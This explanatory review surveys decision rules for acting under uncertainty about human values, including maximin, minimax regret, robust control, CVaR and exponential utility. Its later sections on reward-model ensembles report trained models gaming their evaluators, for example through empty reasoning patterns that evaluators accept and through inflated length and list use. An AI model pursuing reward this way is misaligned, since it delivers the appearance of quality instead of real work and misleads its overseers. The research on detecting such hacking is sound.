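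They also admit that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava if it had seen neither before, and suggest that it ask the designer about unfamiliar things. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combined cautious planning with such questions. A simulated designer repeatedly chose which of several reward functions worked best in each of a batch of small grid worlds. When new features kept appearing, the cautious planner's rewards varied about half as much as those of a planner that maximised the average. But the cautious planner earned much less while the true reward function was uncertain, sometimes staying near the start instead of reaching its goal. Liampas calls this "blindness to success". The loss disappeared once the designer's answers had identified the true function.

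### Planning to limit regret

Measuring regret avoids having to choose a baseline, because adding a constant to every reward under one function raises the best achievable reward by the same amount, so regret stays the same. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply minimax regret to planning over many steps. If a policy's largest regret over all the possible functions is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever function is true.

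The planner finds the minimax-regret policy by treating the problem as a game against an imagined opponent who chooses the reward function. It starts with a few reward functions and computes the policy whose largest regret over them is smallest. It then searches all the possible functions for the one that gives this policy the most regret, adds that function to the list and repeats. It stops when no function gives the policy more regret than those already on the list. The exact search is practical only for small problems, but a faster approximation had an average error of well under 10%. Maximin takes less computation. The regret calculation also has to hold the opponent to one reward function throughout, because an opponent that could change the function at every step would be too powerful.

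The same calculation shows which questions are useful. Regan and Boutilier ask yes-or-no questions about whether a particular reward is above the midpoint of its possible range. They choose rewards that are very uncertain and often collected, by the current policy or by the policy that would beat it by the most.

In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this method found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, and one that was certain to be optimal after fewer than 100. Most of the uncertainty remained at the end, when the combined width of the ranges was still 67.8% of its original value. In a task of dividing computing resources between two servers, the method asked about only 12% of the possible rewards, compared with 68% for questions based on maximin. The minimax-regret policies were also much closer to optimal under the true rewards than the maximin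 policies. Except at the start, they had better worst cases too, because the better questions had ruled out more of the bad possibilities.

These tests assumed that every true reward was within its stated range and that every answer was correct. One wrong answer could exclude the true reward and remove the guarantee.

### Robust control in economics

Economists use worst-case rules when they distrust their models. In the version in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004), a decision maker has a model that is probably close to the truth and imagines an opponent who distorts it to do as much damage as possible. Each distortion carries a penalty for the opponent, so large ones are rarely worthwhile. The decision maker then chooses the best policy against this opponent.

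For example, suppose a controller faces a gap of 10 and can close u of it at a cost of u². The opponent then widens the remaining gap by w, for a penalty of θw², and the controller pays the square of the result. For θ above 1, the opponent does best with w = (10 − u)/(θ − 1), so the controller should minimise

u² + (10 − u)² × θ/(θ − 1).

If θ is very large, the opponent does almost nothing and the best u is about 5. At θ = 2, the opponent widens the gap by 3.3 and the best u rises to 6.7. A controller who forecast that the gap would grow by 3.3 would also choose 6.7.

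Hansen and Sargent show that this works more generally in linear-quadratic problems. A robust decision maker can first optimise as if the future were known, as in ordinary certainty equivalence, and then plug in a pessimistic forecast. The same rule suits someone who trusts the model but dislikes risk in a particular way. In their model of a household, distrust of its income forecasts has exactly the same effect on saving as raising its discount factor from 0.9971 to 0.9995. An assistant that watched only the household's saving could therefore mistake distrust of its forecasts for patience.

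Early studies of monetary policy found that worst-case rules react more strongly to news, but these rules can also be cautious. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, derives the maximin response to Brainard's problem. In the heater example, suppose the target is 10 degrees and the assistant knows only that each unit of heating warms the room by between L and H degrees. If L is above zero, the maximin setting is 20/(L + H), where the largest possible undershoot equals the largest possible overshoot.

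| Range of strengths | Robust setting |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.8 to 2 | 7.1 |
| 0.2 to 1.2 | 14.3 |
| 0.01 to 2 | 9.95 |
| −0.01 to 2 | 0 |

The robust response is weaker than the response under certainty if the range extends further towards strong effects, stronger if it extends further towards weak ones, and the same if it extends equally both ways. The last two rows show that the response can switch suddenly. If the heater might cool the room even slightly, the rule is to leave it off. If its weakest possible effect is slightly positive, the rule is to set it to 9.95, which reduces the largest possible miss only from 10 degrees to 9.9 but could warm the room by nearly 20 degrees. Under Brainard's rule, which uses probabilities, the response changes gradually.

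### Objections from economists

Barlevy illustrates the debate with a hiker lost in a forest, one mile from a straight road but unsure in which direction. Walking a mile out and then following a circle around the starting point always reaches the road within about 7.28 miles. A better route cuts the longest possible walk to about 6.40 miles. But another route might reach the road sooner on average.

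One objection is that a policy designed for the worst case may do badly in more likely cases. Barlevy replies that someone who can't assign probabilities also can't say that the worst case is unlikely. This reply is much weaker for an assistant that has watched its user for months and has good reason to put the odds at 99–1.

*Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (Sims, 2001) also points out that maximin can lead to inconsistent choices. Someone who applies it afresh to each decision can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose they are given a ticket that pays 10 if the user wants the sea. Its worst case is 0, so they sell it for 1. Later they are given a ticket that pays 10 if the user wants the mountains, and they sell that for 1 too. They end up with 2, although keeping both tickets would have guaranteed 10. Barlevy considers it a matter of taste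 whether such results are a reason to reject the rule, and notes that many people in experiments prefer known odds to unknown ones.

The choice of models can also be arbitrary. The road must be somewhere on a known circle around the hiker, but a central bank has no complete list of possible economies. Economists usually start from one model and include others within some distance of it, so the answer depends on the distance they choose.

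Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, measured how much the average loss rises when an interest-rate rule is adjusted to reduce the worst-case loss across four models used at the European Central Bank. They started from the rule with the lowest average loss when all four models are equally likely. From there, the worst-case loss could be cut by at most 7%, and each 1% cut raised the average loss by only roughly 1%.

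### Can a better average do the same job?

Armstrong (2021), in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, argues that any good reason for using a worst-case rule can also be used to improve the average. If averaging causes a problem, designers should ask how bad it is and what they would give up to avoid it, then build the answer into the candidate reward functions.

For example, suppose designers choose maximin because a trip to the wrong place would be awful for the user. They could instead keep averaging but value the wrong trip at −10, which protects the user when the risk is substantial but not when it is tiny. At 60–40, plan A then averages 2, so a compromise worth 5.5 wins, as it does under maximin. At 99–1, plan A averages 9.8 and wins.

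Armstrong's main example involves things that might be necessary for anything else to have value, such as the existence of conscious minds. Suppose an AI has a list of 100 such things and knows that exactly one is actually necessary. Losing any one of them has a 1% chance of destroying all other value, so an AI that maximises the average would give one up for a gain of slightly more than 1% elsewhere. A maximin AI would refuse the trade however large the gain, even if the list had a trillion trillion items. If one item were already lost, the maximin AI would sacrifice almost everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it.

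Sims had similarly advised economists to use worst-case calculations to find beliefs worth considering, then discard the results if those beliefs make no sense. Kuester and Wieland did this for their four models. They found that a policymaker who minimised average loss would choose the worst-case policy only by giving most of the weight to the model whose economy is hardest to stabilise. They expect most policymakers to find that weight excessive.

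Such a belief doesn't always exist. According to Barlevy, no set of probabilities for the road's direction makes the hiker's 6.40-mile route the shortest on average. One can instead justify the route by changing the goal, for example by assuming that each extra mile is more tiring than the last. Armstrong allows this kind of change in his argument, but says that it is "not fully proven".

### Opponents and missing numbers

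A reader of *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* replied with the example of an enemy who places landmines to do the most damage. Suppose there are two roads and one mine. A driver who thinks the mine is equally likely to be on either road has no reason to vary the route, but an enemy who notices the habit will mine the usual road. If the driver picks a road at random each time, the chance of taking the mined road is one half wherever the mine is. A worst-case calculation gives this strategy directly.

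Maximising an average can also lead to it, if the driver's belief includes how the enemy responds to the driver's habits, but working out that response requires the same calculation. Worst-case reasoning can therefore be the right way to predict an opponent, though it's still an open question whether the final decision should maximise an average. The case for maximin is weaker for the holidaymaker's assistant than for a chatbot facing people who write prompts to trick it, because nobody chose the holidaymaker's values to defeat the assistant.

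Armstrong's argument is harder to apply when designers can't put numbers on their reasons. Suppose they trust the assistant's list of users but believe only that the probability of wanting the sea is between 0.3 and 0.9. Plan A's average is then between 3 and 9, so a compromise worth 5.5 has the higher guaranteed average. If they can narrow the range to between 0.58 and 0.62, plan A averages at least 5.8 and wins. Choosing the plan with the highest guaranteed average takes the worst case over beliefs instead of over users, so evidence can still change the choice. Designers willing to treat 0.3 and 0.9 as equally likely would return to a probability of 0.6 and choose plan A.

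Barlevy concludes that no rule is uniquely correct without probabilities. Armstrong favours a carefully built average but accepts that maximin might be safer in practice if people are too biased to estimate their own preferences well. An assistant that can form even rough odds therefore has a good reason to use them, but a designer who distrusts those odds can reasonably give up some average performance for a guarantee that doesn't depend on them.

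### No protection against an unlisted value

Worst-case rules protect only against the possibilities they include. If the holiday assistant considers only the sea and the mountains, a compromise worth 5.5 under either seems to guarantee 5.5, but it is worth nothing to a user who wants to stay at home. Maximin and minimax regret therefore depend on realizability, just as averaging does.

Adding candidates helps, but it weakens the guarantee. Suppose the designers add a user who values staying at home at 10 and any trip at 0, while the other two value staying at home at 0. The best guarantee falls from 5.5 to about 3.5, which the assistant achieves by choosing the compromise with 65% probability and choosing home otherwise. It would do this even if nearly all the evidence suggested that the user preferred the sea. Averaging handles a long list of candidates better because an unlikely candidate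 with ordinary stakes barely affects the choice.

Inverse reward design protected the robot from lava, which the designer had forgotten. This worked because some of the robot's possible reward functions penalised lava, even in the versions without a lava feature. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method could fail if the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, because probably no weighted sum of those values would match the true reward.

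Sims found the same gap in studies of robust monetary policy. The policies in those studies guarded against small errors in the models' coefficients, but the models left out the possibility that interest rates would reach zero and the central bank would lose control of prices.

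## What do risk-sensitive rules add between the average and the worst case?

A risk-sensitive rule uses the probabilities, as averaging does, but gives extra weight to bad results. The most common version relies on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Take the worst half of cases for plan A in the holiday example. The user wants the mountains with probability 0.4, and the plan is then worth 0. The other 0.1 comes from cases where it is worth 10, so the average is

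(0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.5 = 2.

If the chosen fraction is 100%, CVaR equals the mean, 6. At 40% or less, it equals the worst case, 0. Unlike maximin, CVaR also changes with the evidence. At odds of 99–1, the worst half averages 9.8.

An assistant can combine the two measures by scoring each plan at λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR, where λ is the weight on the mean. Plan A then scores 2 + 4λ. A sure compromise worth 5 scores 5 for any λ, so it scores higher than Plan A when λ is below 0.75.

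| Option | Mean | Worst half | Score at λ = 0.9 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 | 2 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Plan B | 4 | 0 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Compromise | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Caution alone isn't a sign of such a rule, since Brainard's policymaker was cautious while minimising an average loss.

### Planning with CVaR

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) applies this combined score to policies that act over many steps. Its method, BROIL, samples reward functions from the assistant's belief and computes a policy's expected return under each. It then finds the policy with the best combined score.

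They compute CVaR with the formula

CVaR = the highest value, over all σ, of σ − E[max(σ − X, 0)] / (1 − α),

where X is the return and 1 − α is the chosen worst fraction. For plan A and the worst half, the best σ is 10. The result falls short of 10 by 4 on average, so the formula gives 10 − 4/0.5 = 2.

The formula makes the problem a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are σ and the number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Expected return is linear in these counts, and so are the constraints that link visits to a state with arrivals there. Dividing an action's count by the total for its state gives the probability of taking that action. BROIL solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

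A second version uses regret, which measures each return relative to the human demonstrator's return under the same reward function. This removes the arbitrary zero point, which is also a problem for maximin.

In one test, a factory decides when to replace parts in ageing machines. Doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. The policy that maximised mean reward never replaced a part. When BROIL optimised only for the worst 1% of cases (λ = 0), it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved results in the worst cases and lowered mean return only slightly.

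In another test, one demonstration suggested red squares were bad without showing how bad. The mean-reward policy took a shortcut through them. A worst-case method called LPAL avoided them, but it also tried to copy how often the demonstrator visited each type of square, so it moved erratically and didn't always finish quickly. With a low λ, BROIL's regret version also avoided red squares, and it beat LPAL on the mean and CVaR. Brown and colleagues scored the policies over the same belief BROIL had used for planning, so the results illustrate the trade-off but don't test whether it serves people better.

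BROIL is a fixed-belief policy, since its linear program assumes that the assistant will learn nothing more. It also measures risk over reward functions after averaging out chance events, so it treats a fair coin toss between plans A and B as a guaranteed 5, as maximin did. If the compromise is worth less than 5 and λ is below 0.75, BROIL prefers the coin toss to plan A. The coin toss lowers the user's chance of getting the right holiday from 60% to 50%, but makes that chance the same whichever plan the user wants. This helps only if the assistant's odds are wrong or both kinds of user deserve protection.

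The linear program needs a list of states and a model of how actions change them. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) remove both requirements in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* by improving a policy in small steps. Each step gives more weight to the reward functions under which the policy is doing badly. When λ = 0.5 and the tail is set at the worst 5%, each reward function in the tail counts 21 times as much as one outside it.

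In Javed and colleagues' test, a simulated robot learned from three ranked pairs of demonstrations to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. It collected 8.4 pieces on average, compared with 1.6 for a robot trained on the mean reward function and 2.6 for one trained on the best-fitting reward function. The demonstrations had left it unclear whether the reward came from collecting rubbish or just from being in the white area. The mean reward function gave both about equal value, but some candidate reward functions penalised the white area, so a robot that had to do well under those couldn't just stay there. Javed and colleagues reported results for the best λ they tried, which may overstate how well the method works. Training also became unstable when λ was close to 0.

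Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, use less computation by turning the belief into one cautious reward function before the robot sets out. Their simulated robot completely avoided dangerous terrain in two of three test scenarios.

### Exponential utility

Another rule, which Hansen and Sargent trace to Jacobson (1973) and Whittle (1990), values an uncertain reward X at

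−β log E[e^(−X/β)].

A smaller β means more aversion to risk. As β shrinks, the rule's value for plan A falls smoothly from the mean to the worst case. The last column shows a common approximation, which subtracts the variance divided by 2β from the mean.

| β | Exponential rule | Mean minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.88 | 5.88 |
| 10 | 4.77 | 4.80 |
| 1 | 0.92 | −6.00 |

The compromise worth 5 ranks first when β is below about 12.3. At β = 1, the approximation gives plan A a value below its worst possible result, which is lower than its average could be under any set of probabilities.

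Imagining an opponent who distorts the assistant's probabilities leads to the same values. The opponent replaces the belief p with q to make the mean plus a penalty, β × D(q, p), as small as possible. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) under q, which grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. At β = 10, the opponent lowers the probability of the sea from 0.6 to 0.36. Plan A's mean falls to 3.56, and adding the penalty of 1.21 gives 4.77 again.

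To see why, let q* be the belief proportional to p × e^(−X/β). For any q, the mean plus the penalty equals

−β log E[e^(−X/β)] + β × D(q, q*).

The divergence is zero when q equals q* and positive otherwise, so the opponent chooses q* and leaves exactly the exponential value.

In linear-quadratic problems with bell-shaped noise, this opponent acts like the one in robust control. Take the earlier controller, who can close u of a gap of 10 at a cost of u². Suppose noise with variance s² then shifts the remaining gap, and the controller pays the square of the result. Applied to costs, the exponential rule minimises β log E[e^(cost/β)], which works out as

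u² + (10 − u)² × β/(β − 2s²) + a constant.

The divergence penalty for shifting the mean of the noise by w is βw²/(2s²). This is the robust controller's penalty θw² with θ = β/(2s²), so the multiplier above is θ/(θ − 1), the same as in robust control. With s² = 1 and β = 4, θ is 2, and both methods close about 6.7 of the gap. The opponent would also increase the variance of the noise, but that changes only the constant. Hansen and Sargent show that the two methods also match for decisions over many periods.

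More noise wouldn't change how a controller that minimised the average cost acts, but it makes a controller using the exponential rule act more strongly. If β is 2s² or less, the expected exponential is infinite for every action, so the rule can't rank the actions.

### Disagreement among reward models

Chatbot developers can approximate a belief over reward functions by training several reward models and treating their disagreement as uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

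A larger model stood in for people, and in one version 25% of the training labels were wrong. With those labels, choosing the response with the highest mean score eventually reduced true quality as the number of responses to choose from grew, up to 12,500. The two cautious rules prevented this decline. When the researchers instead trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but stopping it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot.

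*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data and got less encouraging results. In a summarisation task, summaries were selected using either one reward model or five, and a larger reward model then compared them with the original chatbot's. It scored the selected summaries higher 85.3% of the time with one model, 87.3% with five that shared their initial training on general text, and 90% with five that had done that training separately. Taking the mean of the models' scores usually worked about as well as more cautious rules.

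The reward models all missed some of the same failures. Lists appeared in about 8% of answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant, but in roughly half of the trained chatbot's answers. In the summarisation task, outputs doubled in length. All the reward models had learned to score these features highly, so they gave similar scores to responses far outside their training data.

To make better use of disagreement, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, penalise changes in a chatbot's behaviour more heavily where reward estimates are uncertain. In a simulated choice among three options, ignoring the uncertainty gave a 39% chance of doing worse than the starting policy, compared with 0.15% for their method. The simulation assumed known variances and independent errors. With real language models, results varied less between training runs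 with their method, but this is weak evidence of an improvement because a chatbot that never changed would vary least.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) apply the exponential rule to the scores of several reward models in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. The rule approaches the mean score as β grows large and the lowest score as β shrinks. If the belief about the reward is bell-shaped, the rule exactly equals the mean minus a variance penalty. They recommend this penalty for small groups of models, even though a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%.

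The computation required is another obstacle. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes getting calibrated uncertainty estimates from a single reward model and giving responses with uncertain rewards less influence on training. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) leaves the chatbot unchanged and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each response's score before choosing the one with the highest score.

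### When all the models share an error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can miss the most dangerous errors. Suppose each of J models reports the true quality of a response plus a shared error c and an independent error of its own, u. Then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

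Adding models reduces the second part of the error but not Var(c), and disagreement among the models doesn't depend on c. If every model overrates a response by 3 points, their scores are the same as if the response were 3 points better. Detecting this shared error requires evidence from outside the group.

One test compared several rules for using five models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, while choosing by the lowest score and applying an uncertainty penalty each gave 13. A single model, selected in advance as the best, chose correctly for 9. The test was small and the answers came from a weak model, so the results can't rule out a modest benefit from caution.

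AI judges can share much of their error. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. This follows from the formula J/(1 + (J − 1) × correlation), where J is the number of judges. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one.

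Training can exploit these shared weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a model on maths problems with a reward averaged over four evaluators. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. A penalty on disagreement would do little against patterns that the evaluators agree on. In a version with one evaluator, showing it the correct answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse, which averaging over four evaluators had not done.

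### Objections to risk aversion over values

One objection is that these rules count harm twice. Decision theorists usually set a person's reward scale from choices between gambles, so that a reward of 5 is exactly as good to the person as an even chance of 10 or 0. The rewards therefore already include any dislike of disappointment. On that scale, a person would choose a 60% chance of their ideal holiday over the compromise worth 5, but an assistant with λ = 0.5 would book the compromise. If a wrong holiday is worse than its reward reflects, designers should lower that reward, as Armstrong argued in reply to maximin.

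CVaR also violates the independence axiom of expected utility, under which adding the same chance of the same result to two options shouldn't reverse a preference between them. Suppose the user has a 50% chance of wanting to stay at home, in which case both trips are worth 0. If the user wants to travel, the odds are still 60–40. Before booking, the assistant will learn whether the user wants to travel, and it plans with λ = 0.5 and the worst half of cases.

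| Option | Mean | Worst half | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, before learning | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Compromise, before learning | 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Plan A, once the user wants to travel | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Compromise, once the user wants to travel | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The assistant plans to book a trip to the sea if the user wants to travel. When it learns that they do, it switches to the compromise, even though it had planned for this case and learned nothing about which place they prefer. If it had already paid a deposit on the sea trip, it would lose that money.

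The exponential rule avoids this reversal when applied to the total reward, because it ranks plans by the expected value of −e^(−X/β). That makes it an expected-utility rule with a different utility function, so only the double-counting objection remains.

The best defence of caution is that uncertainty about values differs from uncertainty about outcomes. If the assistant books the sea, a user who wants the mountains is certain to get the wrong holiday, so we can't infer from their attitude to gambles how to weigh their loss against the gain of a different user who might have been there instead. Brown and colleagues make a similar distinction and criticise earlier methods that guard only against chance events.

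This defence shows that the reward scale doesn't settle the question, but it doesn't by itself justify caution. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian rule with the signs reversed, β log E[e^(X/β)], under which uncertainty makes an option more attractive. At β = 10, this rule gives plan A a value of 7.09. The case for caution therefore needs a further reason, such as distrust of the odds, doubt about how the candidates' scales compare, or a search that favours overrated options.

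The number of decisions also matters. If an assistant books trips for 100 users whose preferences are independent, plan A earns a total of 600 on average and about 561 in the worst half of cases, while the compromise earns 500. CVaR ranks plan A higher when applied to the total, but ranks the compromise higher when applied to each booking. If the assistant has misread all 100 users in the same way, the errors don't cancel, and the total is as risky as a single booking with stakes 100 times as large.
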